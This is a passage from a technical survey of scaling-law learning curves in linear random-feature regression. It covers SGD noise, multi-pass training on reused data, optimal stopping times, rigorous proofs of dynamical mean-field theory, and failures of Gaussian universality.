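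- If the student has fewer parameters than the teacher has features, the error it cannot remove keeps the gradient from vanishing.
- A wide student with small batches reaches a limit set by the noise, with an effective step size of about 2B/Σ_kλ_k. This is the point where Φ reaches 1, so the optimizer drives itself to the stability limit of the Volterra equation.
- With large enough batches, the step size stops at 2/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H_A and even full gradient descent becomes unstable.

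From then on the student trains roughly like SGD with a constant step size. In the noise-limited regime, doubling the batch size nearly doubles the step size and, for the same compute, halves the number of steps. Flatter spectra extend this regime. At α = 0.2 and β = 1.1, the curves of loss against compute nearly coincide over a range of batch sizes.

Experiments on linearized residual networks trained on CIFAR-5M were consistent with both the accelerated decay and its breakdown. Lavie and colleagues present the method as a way to isolate a mechanism and do not recommend it as a practical optimizer.

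### When the batches come from a fixed dataset

If each batch is a random selection from n stored examples, the noise depends on the training error instead of the population risk. Atanasov and colleagues derive a pair of Volterra equations for this case. Let S = XᵀX/n be the sample covariance, P = AᵀA/M and Q = PS. In continuous time, with χ = γ/B, the training error R̂ and the population risk R satisfy

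R̂(t) = F̂(t) + χ ∫₀ᵗ Tr[e^(−2Q(t−s))Q²] R̂(s) ds,

R(t) = F(t) + χ ∫₀ᵗ Tr[e^(−2Q(t−s))QPH] R̂(s) ds.

F̂ and F are the two errors under gradient flow. One can solve the first equation alone and substitute the result into the second. If the student can fit all its training examples, R̂ goes to zero and the noise of SGD disappears by itself. Otherwise, a constant step size keeps adding noise throughout training.

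The derivation approximates an example drawn from the dataset as a new Gaussian input with covariance S, and it omits the same small part of the gradient variance as DMFT. Atanasov and colleagues cite partial proofs and numerical evidence for this simplified model but do not prove it themselves.

As in the calculation for finite width, F(t) requires two frequencies. For a student of unlimited width, a Fourier transform turns it into a product of two inverses with H between them, which do not combine into one because S and H do not commute. For any fixed matrix T in the middle, the two-point formula is

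(S + zI)⁻¹ T (S + z′I)⁻¹ ≈ (κκ′/(zz′)) [G T G′ + c·G H G′],

where G = (H + κI)⁻¹, a prime marks a quantity evaluated at z′, and

c = (1/n) Tr(THGG′)/(1 − Γ), Γ = (1/n) Tr(H²GG′).

GTG′ is the result for two students trained on separate datasets. The correction with c arises because both inverses contain the same examples, and it vanishes as n grows. With T = H, the bracket reduces to GHG′/(1 − Γ). Letting both frequencies go to zero then gives the replica prediction for clean labels, bias/(1 − γ′).

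One formula covers all of training. It applies to kernel regression, with the kernel's eigenvalues as λ_k, and a similar average over the projection extends it to students of finite width. A different choice of T gives the error when the test inputs and training inputs have different covariances. With unlimited data, a single inverse is enough, so Paquette and colleagues did not need the two-point version. The derivation keeps only the diagrams that dominate in large systems, as Maloney and colleagues did for the static problem, and gives no error bound.

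Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, apply DMFT to a dataset whose features all have equal strength. Each training step includes each example with a fixed probability. Because they let the step size go to zero, this probability affects only the speed of training, and the final errors are those of gradient flow. Their formula adds the effect of random starting weights. When n = D/2, starting weights as large as the teacher's raise the unlearned signal from 0.5 to 1.

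With fewer examples than features, the response to a small push never dies out, so the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which relates responses to natural fluctuations in equilibrium, fails. Li and Goldenfeld think this lasting memory is why very large models generalize well. In this model, however, the memory is the frozen subspace described earlier, which preserves the student's starting error. The test error falls beyond the interpolation peak because fitting the noise adds less error. As features are added without limit, the excess risk returns to its value before training.

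In the bounds of Chen and colleagues for reused data, the noise from a batch of B distinct examples carries the factor

(n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

For 1,000 stored examples, the factor is 1 for batches of one, about 0.1 for batches of 10, and 0 for the full dataset. The remaining error comes from the dataset itself, so changing the batch size cannot remove it.

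## What has been proved when the data are reused?

The one-pass theorem cannot be used to test DMFT's predictions for gradient flow on a fixed dataset. Lin, Wu and Bartlett proved bounds for that setting, keeping the one-pass theorem's inputs, teacher, noise and projection but letting the student take L steps on n stored examples, where L can be far larger than n.

### Full-batch gradient descent

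For β below α + 1 and label noise of constant variance, the expected excess risk of full-batch gradient descent equals, up to constant factors,

M^(-(β−1)) + (γL_eff)^(-(β−1)/α) + min(M, (γL_eff)^(1/α))/n,

where L_eff = L/log₂ L comes from the same halving schedule as n_eff. With a constant step size, L itself takes the place of L_eff. As before, the statement holds with high probability over the projection, and the constants depend only on α and β.

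The terms are again the approximation error, the bias and the variance. In the one-pass formula, n_eff appears in both the bias and the variance. When the data are reused, the number of steps sets the bias, and the variance is the number of learned modes, k* = min(M, (γL_eff)^(1/α)), divided by the number of examples.

The formula applies until γL_eff reaches a small constant times n^α. By then the number of modes the student has learned is a fixed fraction of n, so the theorem covers almost all of training except the final stage, when the student comes close to fitting all the examples.

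We can derive the same variance from the DMFT equations. Suppose the width is unlimited and k* is much smaller than n, so that both response functions are close to 1. The label noise then contributes

Σ_k λ_k²σ²/(n z z′(z + λ_k)(z′ + λ_k))

to the correlation function C_h. Transforming both frequencies back to time t gives

(σ²/n) Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t))².

A learned mode adds σ²/n to the error and an unlearned mode adds almost nothing, so the sum is about σ²k*/n. For α = 2, this sum is 1.04σ²√t/n. The bias and approximation error in the theorem also have the exponents that DMFT predicts. Within its range, the theorem therefore confirms the DMFT learning curve up to constant factors at finite time, sample size and width.

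### The extra noise of multi-pass SGD

Because the weights of multi-pass SGD equal those of gradient descent on average, its random choices of examples can only add to the expected error. If γ is at most of order 1/log n, and k* is below M, the added fluctuation error is at most a constant times

log n · (k*/L_eff + γk*/n).

The k*/L_eff part roughly equals the variance that one pass over L fresh examples would leave. Choosing examples at random adds new noise at every step, which averages out over L steps, but the noise in the stored labels is fixed and averages out only over n examples. The γk*/n part is no larger than the variance of gradient descent, because γ log n is at most a constant.

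When β is at most α, the fluctuation error is at most of the same order as the other errors, so multi-pass SGD learns as well as full-batch gradient descent with 1/n of the computation per step. With α = 2, β = 1.5, 10,000 examples and the smallest sufficient width, gradient descent needs about 10¹² operations to reach its best error, while multi-pass SGD needs about 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms.

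The upper bound on the fluctuation error holds for γL_eff up to n^((1−ε)α), for any fixed ε > 0, but the matching lower bound holds only up to γL_eff ≈ n. This gap matters little when β ≤ α, because the fluctuation error cannot be negative and the bounds for gradient descent match.

Chen and colleagues prove nearly matching bounds for batches of any size, but only while γL log n is at most a constant times n. Under this condition, large batches let the student process each example many times, but training cannot last longer than one pass of single-example SGD. The theorem therefore does not cover the regime in which reuse improves the exponent. They also tested their rule for choosing batch sizes on reused data, with 512 examples and 512 steps. The rule cut the fluctuation error to 0.66 times its value with equal batches, while the predicted factor was 0.60.

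### When old data count as fresh

The section on power laws showed that fitted noise outweighs the unlearned signal once the student has learned more than about n^(1/β) modes. Until then, for β up to α, the excess risk of multi-pass SGD is of order

M^(-(β−1)) + (γL_eff)^(-(β−1)/α),

which does not depend on n. A student that takes L steps on n stored examples does as well, up to a constant factor, as one that takes L steps on L fresh examples.

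This holds until γL_eff reaches n^(α/β), or for about n^(α/β−1) passes. For α = 2 and β = 1.5, that is about 10 passes over 1,000 examples and 100 passes over a million. For the image task with α ≈ 2.0 and β ≈ 1.15, it is about 3,000 passes over 50,000 examples. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

If the student stops there and is wide enough, with M at least n^(1/β), its excess risk is of order n^(-(β−1)/β), up to logarithmic factors. One pass over the data achieves only the slower rate n^(-(β−1)/α). Further training increases the error, because fitting each new mode adds more error from noise than it removes by learning the signal.

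Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach showed in 2018 that one pass is suboptimal for a class of hard linear regression problems and that several passes can be optimal. Their analysis did not include model size. Lin, Wu and Bartlett add the random projection and the lower bounds. They note that their rate matches the best possible rate for a similar class of problems when α > β > 2 and the student is wide enough. The condition on β excludes the image tasks, whose β is below 1.4.

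Reuse saves data but not computation. For a compute budget C = M·L, the best width M and number of steps L are the same as in one pass, but the student needs only C^(β/(1+α)) examples instead of one for each step. With α = 2, β = 1.5 and a budget of 10¹² operations, a student with 10,000 parameters takes 100 million steps, using either 100 million fresh examples or 100 passes over a million examples.

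For β between α and α + 1, reuse does not improve the exponent. The fluctuation error exceeds the unlearned signal unless the step size shrinks. The best choice proved so far is about n steps of size n^(-(1−α/β)), which gives the same rate as one pass, n^(-(β−1)/β).

Lin, Wu and Bartlett connect their result with the finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that language models learn almost as well from repeated text as from new text for up to about four passes. The linear model predicts a similar effect, but the number of passes over which it holds grows with the size of the dataset and depends on the exponents α and β. Nobody has measured these exponents for the language models in question, so the four-pass finding neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem.

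### How the proof handles a fixed dataset

Reusing data creates two difficulties that a single pass avoids. Training depends on the sample covariance matrix while the test error depends on the population covariance matrix, and the weights depend on examples that the student will be trained on again.

Let H_A be the population covariance of the student's inputs and Ĥ the covariance of the n stored inputs. With a constant step size, the bias after L steps is

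v∗ᵀ C H_A C v∗, where C = (I − γĤ)^L.

The two matrices do not commute, a problem that physicists handle by calculating at two frequencies. The proof instead replaces H_A with something that commutes with C, at the price of a constant factor. With λ = 1/(γL), it shows that with high probability

H_A ≤ c(Ĥ + λI).

This means the variance of the inputs along any direction is at most c times the sample variance plus λ. The inequality can fail only if the sample badly underestimates the variance along a direction where it is well above λ. With n Gaussian examples, this almost never happens if fewer than about n/4 directions have variance that large. The n/4 condition limits the theorem to γL of order n^α.

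Substituting the inequality leaves only powers of Ĥ, so each eigenvector of Ĥ can be treated separately. An eigenvector with eigenvalue μ contributes at most μ(1 − γμ)^(2L) + λ, which is of order 1/(γL). The rest of the argument follows the one-pass proof.

The lower bound on the bias uses the average of C over datasets. Squared error averaged over datasets is at least the squared error of the average student, and for Gaussian inputs the average of C is diagonal in the eigenbasis of H_A. Flipping the sign of one eigenbasis coordinate in every example gives an equally likely dataset, so the off-diagonal entries average to zero. The proof then shows that the average student has learned little along the directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(γL).

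Reusing examples makes the fluctuation error harder to bound. The size of the sampling noise depends on how large the student's predictions on its own training examples can become. If the weights w were fixed, each prediction x_i·w would be Gaussian, and the largest value over n examples would be easy to bound. But the student's weights depend on x_i, so this bound doesn't apply directly.

The proof therefore compares the gradient-descent student with one that trains on the same data without example i. The second student's weights are independent of x_i, so its prediction on that example is Gaussian. The proof then bounds how much one example can change the weights. Each step scales the example's gradient by 1/n, but the effect builds up over training, which produces the γk*/n part of the fluctuation error.

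The cavity method and the leave-one-out proof both track how the weights respond to one example. The cavity method needs the average response, whereas the proof needs only an upper bound on the response. The proof is therefore rigorous at finite n, but it cannot recover the constants.

Another argument, also adapted from Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, bounds the final error caused by the noise at each step. It expands the deviation from gradient descent as a series, in which each term is at most half as large as the one before if γ|Ax_i|² is at most 1/4 for every example. The largest |Ax_i|² among n Gaussian examples grows like log n, so the step size must shrink as 1/log n. Lin, Wu and Bartlett regard this condition as technical.

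### The simulations

Lin, Wu and Bartlett ran experiments with α = 2, β = 1.5, σ² = 1 and 10,000 teacher features. To measure the exponent in n, they fixed the width M at 1,000 parameters and kept n well below M^β ≈ 32,000, so that the amount of data limited the error. The multi-pass student took about n^(4/3) steps. The theorem predicts an exponent of 0.25 for one pass and 0.33 for many, and the fitted exponents were close to both. Averaging the weights over a run with a constant step size gave similar results.

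With 100,000 examples and narrower students, both methods had the same exponent in width, close to the predicted 0.5. In another experiment, k passes over n examples gave the same error as one pass over kn fresh examples, up to a limit on k.

The simulated student went through its examples in order on each pass, whereas the theorem assumes each step uses an example chosen independently at random. The results suggest that this difference does not affect the exponents.

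### Three exponents for the same data

Bordelon and colleagues predict an exponent of β − 1 in n, which would be 0.5 in these simulations. Their prediction is for a student that trains to the end on clean labels, so the measured values of 0.25 and 0.33 do not contradict it. The table shows how the stopping time and label noise change the exponent for a wide student with β at most α.

| Training | Labels | Learned modes k* | Excess risk | Exponent for α = 2, β = 1.5 |
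|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | Clean or noisy | n^(1/α) | n^(-(β−1)/α) | 0.25 |
| Many passes, stopped at the best time | Noisy | n^(1/β) | n^(-(β−1)/β) | 0.33 |
| To the end | Clean | n | n^(-(β−1)) | 0.50 |
| To the end | Noisy | n | levels off at a multiple of σ² | 0 |

Bordelon and colleagues state the exponent in their main text without a condition on label noise, but it can hold only for clean labels, because noise keeps the error of a fully trained student above a fixed level. They do note that the error can rise late in training when data are limited, and that this is a reason to stop early.

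The work of Lin, Wu and Bartlett also supports the clean-label exponent, although their theorem assumes noisy labels. In their proof, the excess risk of gradient descent above the best M-parameter predictor is exactly

bias + (σ² + approximation error)·V,

where V is of order k*/n. Neither the bias nor V depends on σ². For clean labels, the last product is at most a constant times the approximation error, so it does not change the order of the total. If M is a large enough multiple of n, training until γL_eff is a small constant times n^α then gives an excess risk of order n^(-(β−1)).

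A short argument shows that longer training cannot improve this exponent. The weights of gradient descent start at zero and move only along n directions, one for each example. The one-pass section showed that students confined to M directions have an average error of at least Σ_{k>M} k^(-β). The same reasoning with n directions gives a lower bound of

Σ_{k>n} k^(-β) ≈ n^(-(β−1))/(β−1)

at every time and for every width. For β = 1.5 and n = 1,000 this is 0.063. The replica prediction for a fully trained, very wide student with α = 2 is 0.132, about twice as large.

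### From the clean exponent to the noisy one

Real labels are rarely perfectly clean or very noisy, and in between the exponent depends on the size of the dataset. With noise of variance σ², the student should learn at most about (n/σ²)^(1/β) modes, and it cannot learn more than about n in any case. If n is small, the second limit is the lower one, and the noise hardly matters. The limits cross at

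n_c ≈ (1/σ²)^(1/(β−1)).

At n = n_c, the error of a student trained on clean labels is about σ². The best possible error falls as n^(-(β−1)) below n_c and as n^(-(β−1)/β) above it. Cui and colleagues described this crossover for ridge regression in 2021.

The table lists values of the replica formula for α = 2, β = 1.5 and unlimited width. The last row gives the exponent that an experimenter would measure between 100,000 and a million examples.

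| n | Clean labels, best ridge | σ² = 0.01, best ridge | σ² = 0.01, no ridge | σ² = 1, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.381 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.611 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.126 | 0.142 | 0.264 |
| 10,000 | 0.0384 | 0.0426 | 0.0518 | 0.118 |
| 100,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0155 | 0.0232 | 0.0537 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00384 | 0.00620 | 0.0142 | 0.0247 |
| Last exponent | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

For σ² = 0.01, n_c is about 10,000. The crossover is slow. Even with the best ridge, the exponent between 100,000 and a million examples is 0.40, about midway between 0.50 and 0.33. A straight line fitted to such data would match neither theory, although the formula describes the whole curve. The simulations of Lin, Wu and Bartlett use σ² = 1, for which n_c is about 1, so they lie entirely on the noisy side of the crossover.

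For hard targets, n_c can be very large. With β = 1.15, as in the image task, and σ² = 0.01, it is about 10¹³ examples, so this much label noise would not change the best exponent on any dataset of practical size.

The crossover has now been proved for ridge regression with wide random features. The best ridge penalty is never of smaller order than n^(-α), and the theorem of Defilippis and colleagues covers penalties of that order or larger, so the replica formula gives the right curve, including its constants. For gradient descent, the identity above gives the crossover up to constant factors. The best stopping time minimizes the sum of the unlearned signal and the fitted noise σ²k*/n, and both terms have proved upper and lower bounds for every σ².

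### The best time to stop

DMFT also supplies the constant in the best stopping time. Let the unlearned signal be B·t^(-(β−1)/α) and the fitted noise V₀σ²t^(1/α)/n, where B and V₀ depend only on α and β. Their sum is smallest at

t = [(β−1)(B/V₀)(n/σ²)]^(α/β).

At that time, the fitted noise is β − 1 times the unlearned signal. For α = 2 and β = 1.5, the best time is 0.66(n/σ²)^(4/3), provided the student has learned far fewer modes than it has examples. With σ² = 1 and a step size of 0.1, this time is about 66 passes over 1,000 examples or 143 passes over 10,000.

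Kramp and colleagues derive an optimal stopping time from a DMFT with a different source of noise. Their labels are clean, but random kicks disturb the weights throughout training, with a strength given by a temperature T. Despite the words "random feature regression" in the paper's title, the student has the same features as the teacher, so there is no width limit. The teacher's weights are equally strong on all modes (β = α). Their best time is

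t = (α − 1)/(2αT),

which does not depend on the amount of data. This seems to conflict with the theorem, but their loss adds up the errors on the examples instead of averaging them, which speeds up training by a factor of n. On the clock used here, the best time is n(α − 1)/(2αT). It is proportional to n, as the theorem's n^(α/β) is for β = α, so about one pass of SGD is enough for this target.

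Their other results translate in the same way. The variance becomes Tk*/n up to a constant, so the kicks act like label noise of variance T. The error at the best stopping time falls as (n/T)^(-(α−1)/α), again matching the theorem's exponent for β = α. They neglect the memory term in the bias to obtain these power laws. This is reasonable at the best stopping time if n is large, because the student has learned only about n^(1/α) modes by then.

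Kramp and colleagues tested the predicted stopping time with 100 examples, 100 features and α = 1.5, averaging over 5,000 datasets at each temperature. The measured times follow the predicted line. The predicted error is less accurate at these sizes because a finite number of features leaves out the weakest modes, which lowers the error by an amount of order D^(-(α−1)). This amount shrinks slowly with D when α is close to 1.

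They also added a ridge penalty in the same setting. Its strength hardly affected the lowest error or when the student reached it, but a stronger penalty limited how far the error rose afterwards. The penalty mainly affects weak modes, which the student has barely begun to learn at the best stopping time.

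## Has dynamical mean-field theory itself been proved?

The finite-sample bounds of the previous sections confirm most of the exponents that DMFT predicts, but their proofs never use the DMFT equations. A proof of DMFT itself would show that the learning curve of a large random student converges to the solution of those equations, including the constants. Since 2021 mathematicians have proved this for a growing range of training methods. Their theorems hold the training time fixed as the system grows, so they don't cover most of the power laws.

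### Theorems for a fixed training time

*The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021) gave the first result to cover gradient flow on a fixed dataset. The paper takes n and D to infinity at a fixed ratio and follows training up to a time T chosen in advance. In this limit, the trajectories of the D weights have the same distribution as the typical variable of the DMFT equations, which have exactly one solution. The theorem covers many smooth losses and two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units. A linear teacher can be included as an extra set of fixed weights. For Gaussian inputs, the result extends to averages of squares, and therefore to the population risk. This proves the DMFT learning curve at any fixed time for features of equal strength and unlimited width.

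Their proof replaces gradient flow with small discrete steps, then uses a change of variables to write each step as a function of the iterates of approximate message passing (AMP). Like gradient descent, AMP multiplies by the data matrix and its transpose in turn, but it also subtracts a correction at each step that cancels the memory term. Its variables therefore stay Gaussian, and earlier theorems give their covariances. The change of variables restores the memory term for gradient descent.

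The hardest part is letting the step size go to zero. Each guess for the correlation and response functions determines a typical trajectory, which in turn determines a new guess. Celentano and colleagues show that this map from old guess to new is a contraction, meaning it brings any two different guesses closer together, so the equations have a single solution.

*Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* works with discrete steps throughout and allows momentum and mini-batches, provided that each batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset. Its inputs are Gaussian but can have unequal variances. The proof uses the fact that, after a few steps, training has used the data matrix X only through its products with a handful of vectors. Given these products, X consists of a known part, which acts along the directions of those vectors and produces the memory, and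 an independent Gaussian matrix, which acts in all other directions and produces the random force. The argument requires the number of directions in the known part to stay fixed while D grows.

Although the theorem is not stated for random projections, it probably covers them for features of equal strength, because one can fix the projection A and treat Ax as the input, as in the one-pass proof.

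Dandi and colleagues made the physicists' cavity derivation of DMFT rigorous. They prove that the distribution of each coordinate converges to the DMFT prediction and that any two coordinates become independent, which justifies the derivation's assumption that averages converge to fixed values. Their theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

Two papers from early 2026 treat SGD with small batches. In *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, Fan and Wang (2026) follow the discrete algorithm over a bounded number of passes through the data. They assume bounded loss gradients, which rules out the squared error. In *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) allow the squared error but replace SGD with stochastic gradient flow, which is gradient flow plus continuous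 Gaussian noise whose mean and covariance match those of the SGD steps. They extend the AMP proof by cutting off rare large noise values and bounding the effect of the cut.

For linear regression, Nishiyama and Imaizumi recover the pair of Volterra equations that gave the training and test errors of SGD on a fixed dataset. This proves the equations for stochastic gradient flow with equal features and unlimited width. Stochastic gradient flow only approximates SGD, and Fan and Wang showed that the two do not agree exactly in high dimensions. The difference can be small in practice, though. In simulations of logistic regression with 1,024 features, 2,048 examples and batches of 10, the measured errors of SGD agreed well with the predictions for stochastic gradient flow.

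In *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, Panahi (2026) first proves that a slightly perturbed version of full-batch training has exactly the same distribution, at every finite n and D, as a surrogate process in which independent Gaussian matrices replace the data. To prove this, Panahi writes the whole trajectory as the solution of an equation with a random Gaussian part. Two such equations have solutions with the same distribution if certain covariances of their random parts agree.

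If certain averages concentrate, as the theorem assumes, the perturbation vanishes as the system grows and the surrogate obeys the DMFT equations. At finite size, removing the perturbation requires setting a real parameter of the theorem to √−1. Panahi claims this step without proof. Like the replica limit c → 0, it uses a formula outside the range where the formula's derivation holds. In a test with 2,000 features and 2,000 examples, the claim closely predicted the size of the fluctuations around DMFT for a smooth activation function, but not for one with a kink. The labels in this work are classes, so the theorem does not apply directly to a linear teacher.

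The table compares the assumptions.

| Source | Training method | Inputs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celentano and colleagues | Gradient flow or gradient descent | Independent features of equal variance, light tails | Fixed |
| *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* | Gradient descent, momentum, SGD with large batches | Gaussian, well-conditioned covariance | Fixed number of steps |
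| Dandi and colleagues | General first-order methods | Independent features of equal variance, light tails | Fixed number of steps |
| Nishiyama and Imaizumi | Stochastic gradient flow | Independent features of equal variance, light tails | Fixed |
| Panahi | Full-batch first-order methods | Gaussian classes, bounded covariance | Fixed number of steps |

All five keep the ratio of n to D fixed as both grow, which is impossible for an infinite spectrum because D is then infinite. A covariance is well-conditioned if the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded. For a power-law spectrum cut off at D features, this ratio is D^α, which grows without bound as D grows and is a million for D = 1,000 and α = 2.

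### Why the order of the limits matters

Suppose that one feature has variance 1/D and carries a signal of variance 1. With unlimited data, the student's squared error on this feature at time t is exp(−2t/D). This error tends to 1 if D goes to infinity before t, which describes training that is short compared with D, and to 0 if t goes to infinity before D, which describes training that is long compared with D.

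The linear student with equal features and n = D shows the same effect. Its fitted noise is predicted to grow as 0.66σ²√t, and the theorems confirm this at every fixed t. But the smallest eigenvalue of a finite dataset is of order 1/D², so the noise stops growing once t is much larger than D² and, for a typical dataset, stays at a few times σ²D. For D = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, the formula gives about 21,000σ², but the actual value is a few thousand σ².

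In well-behaved cases the order makes no difference. Celentano and colleagues prove that the DMFT solution approaches its end point exponentially fast if the loss is strongly convex and n is larger than D, or if the loss is convex and has a ridge penalty. The equations for this end point also describe the minimum of the training loss, which rigorously links the dynamics to the static solution from the replica method. Celentano and colleagues leave open when exponential convergence holds in general.

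Fixing the training time t is a serious restriction for power-law spectra. If n and M grow while t stays fixed, the loss approaches its curve for unlimited data and width. Data begin to limit the student only at t ≈ n^α, which is about a million for α = 2 and n = 1,000. A fixed-time theorem would therefore prove only the power law in training time, even if it were extended to infinite spectra. Proving the power laws in n and M requires letting t grow with them.

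Finite-size results do not remove this restriction by themselves. *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* (2024) describes the distribution of each weight at finite n and D. But Han (2025), in *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, notes that mean-field theorems of this kind hold when the number of steps is bounded or grows very slowly, and calls their long-time validity for gradient descent an open problem.

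Han's own theorem reaches longer times by assuming far more examples than features. The weights then stay close to the deterministic path that gradient descent would follow on the population risk with Gaussian inputs. The distance from this path is at most of order 1/√min(D, n/D), apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of steps. In the worst case this factor grows exponentially, which limits the theorem to about log D steps. If training converges, the theorem can hold until the end. However, with so many examples, the memory terms of DMFT vanish, and so do the effects of limited data that learning curves are meant to show.

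Celentano and colleagues expect their method to extend beyond bounded times, but Panahi warns that corrections could dominate, and DMFT could fail, when the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of examples. For the linear student, the exact solution gives a more direct way to settle whether the fixed-time results extend to longer times.

### A second route for linear models

In a linear model we can write down the weights at time t without following the steps in between. With unlimited width and clean labels, the weight error is exp(−St)w∗, where S is the covariance of the training inputs. Cauchy's integral formula from complex analysis gives

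exp(−St) = (1/2πi) ∮ e^(−zt) (zI − S)⁻¹ dz,

where z runs once around a closed curve that encloses all the eigenvalues of S. The excess risk contains this matrix twice, so

excess risk(t) = (1/2πi)² ∮∮ e^(−(z+z′)t) w∗ᵀ(zI − S)⁻¹ H (z′I − S)⁻¹ w∗ dz dz′.

Time now appears only in the exponential factor. All the dataset's randomness is in a product of two resolvents, which the two-point formula from the section on SGD noise replaces with a deterministic expression.

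Label noise adds the term (σ²/n) Tr[H f(S)], where f(x) = (1 − e^(−tx))²/x. This term contains only one function of S, so a single resolvent is enough. Atanasov and colleagues avoid the separate term by treating the noise as an extra mode of the signal that the student can never learn, with an eigenvalue that shrinks to zero and a variance that stays at σ².

In this formulation, long training requires accuracy at small ridges instead of control over many steps. Let the curve cross the real axis at z = −1/t and stay to the right of that point. The exponential factor is then at most e in size everywhere on the curve. At the crossing, the resolvent is, up to a sign,

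(S + I/t)⁻¹,

the inverse that ridge regression uses with r = 1/t. The correspondence between stopping time and ridge thus reappears as an exact feature of the integral. To follow the student until data limit it, at t ≈ n^α, the deterministic formula must be accurate for ridges down to about n^(-α).

The theorem of Defilippis and colleagues for random features already covers slightly smaller ridges than that. It does not cover complex ridges or products involving two different ridges, and the integral requires both. A proof would also have to show that the total error stays small compared with the loss, which shrinks during training. The peak at M = n is likely to be the hardest case, because small eigenvalues matter most there.

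The random-matrix calculation of Atanasov and colleagues corresponds closely to DMFT. The S-transform of a random dataset, the factor by which the dataset raises the effective ridge, is the reciprocal of the DMFT response function R_Δ. But their definition of equivalence requires a ratio of traces to tend to 1 as the matrices grow, without a rate, so their calculation does not bound the error at a given n, M and t.

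There seems to be no published proof of the random-feature DMFT formula at finite n and M for times that grow with n, though one may exist. The closest known results prove less than this, in different ways.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) allows the training time to grow. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step, and the theorem treats them in the lazy regime, where the network is approximately linear in its weights. With high probability, the loss under gradient flow differs from a deterministic value by at most about

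(1 + t/d)/√d,

where d is the input dimension and the bound leaves out a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d. The difference therefore vanishes for all times up to nearly d^(3/2). A similar bound for the teacher-student model would be a large step, although the bound is absolute and a power-law loss also tends to zero.

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) covers finite width at growing times but models SGD noise with a stochastic differential equation. Its formulas for the loss contain the eigenvalues of the randomly projected covariance H_A, and they hold with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in M. For hard enough targets, training on M random features resembles training on the M strongest modes. For easier targets, the paper leaves open whether they differ. The boundary between these cases is probably β = α + 1, where the stray weights begin to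 dominate the width limit.

For one-pass SGD, the missing step is a proof of Paquette and colleagues' conjecture that the deterministic loss stays accurate uniformly over all training steps. For power-law spectra, the bounds of Lin and colleagues and their successors establish many of the exponents at finite size, and the ridge theorems establish the constants for ridge regression, but the constants of the DMFT curve during training have been derived and not yet proved.

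### Gaussian data and other data

The lower bounds of Lin and colleagues need Gaussian inputs, while their upper bound for one pass needs only a condition on fourth moments. Such a condition usually requires that, along every direction u,

E[(u·x)⁴] ≤ C (E[(u·x)²])²

for one constant C. This rules out directions along which the input is nearly always zero and occasionally very large.

Most of the DMFT theorems in the table assume independent features of equal variance and light tails instead of Gaussian inputs. The limit then depends only on the mean and variance of the features, which is an example of universality. Han proves a similar universality when examples greatly outnumber features. For example, in phase retrieval, where the labels are squares of linear functions, randomly initialized gradient descent behaves universally if n/D is much larger than D. Han's simulations suggest that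 universality can fail when n/D is large but much smaller than D.

Real features are rarely independent, so many calculations assume universality instead of proving it. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) derives its formulas for Gaussian features and applies them to the features of a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It states this step as an assumption and supports it with simulations. Atanasov and colleagues likewise rely on earlier evidence that Gaussian formulas give reasonable learning curves for non-Gaussian features. The measured curves for handwritten digits and clothing images in the replica section also support universality.

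Universality can fail completely, as the following dataset shows. Let each input have exactly one nonzero feature, equal to +1 or −1 at random, and let feature k be the nonzero one with probability λ_k, proportional to k^(-α). The features are uncorrelated and their covariance has the same power-law spectrum as before, but they are far from independent, because whenever one is nonzero all the others are zero.

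A fully trained student with clean labels learns the weight of every feature that occurs in its dataset exactly, and learns nothing about the others. Its excess risk is therefore

Σ_k λ_k(w∗_k)² (1 − λ_k)^n.

Only features with λ_k above about 1/n are likely to occur, so the student learns roughly n^(1/α) modes, whereas with Gaussian inputs it would learn roughly n. The table gives the excess risk for α = 2 and β = 1.5. The Gaussian column uses the replica formula without a ridge.

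| Examples n | Gaussian inputs | One nonzero feature per input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.21 |
| Exponent | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both columns have the same covariance, but their exponents differ by a factor of two. The Gaussian formula fails because it replaces the quadratic form x·Gx with its average. That works when many features contribute to each input, but here a single feature determines the whole value. The data also violate the fourth-moment condition, since the ratio of E[x_k⁴] to the squared variance is 1/λ_k, which is unbounded.

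The effect of label noise also depends on the input distribution. For Gaussian inputs and α = 2, noise leaves a fully trained student with an extra error of about σ², however many examples it has. With one nonzero feature per input, each learned weight is an average over the examples in which its feature occurs, so the extra error falls as n^(-0.5) and the student needs neither a ridge nor early stopping to avoid a plateau.

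A single pass of SGD over clean labels is less sensitive to the distribution. Each visit to feature k multiplies the squared error on that mode by (1 − γ)², so after n steps its average is the starting value times

(1 − λ_k(2γ − γ²))^n.

The student has again learned the modes with λ_k above about 1/n. The error falls as n^(-(β−1)/α), with the same exponent as in the one-pass theorem for Gaussian inputs.
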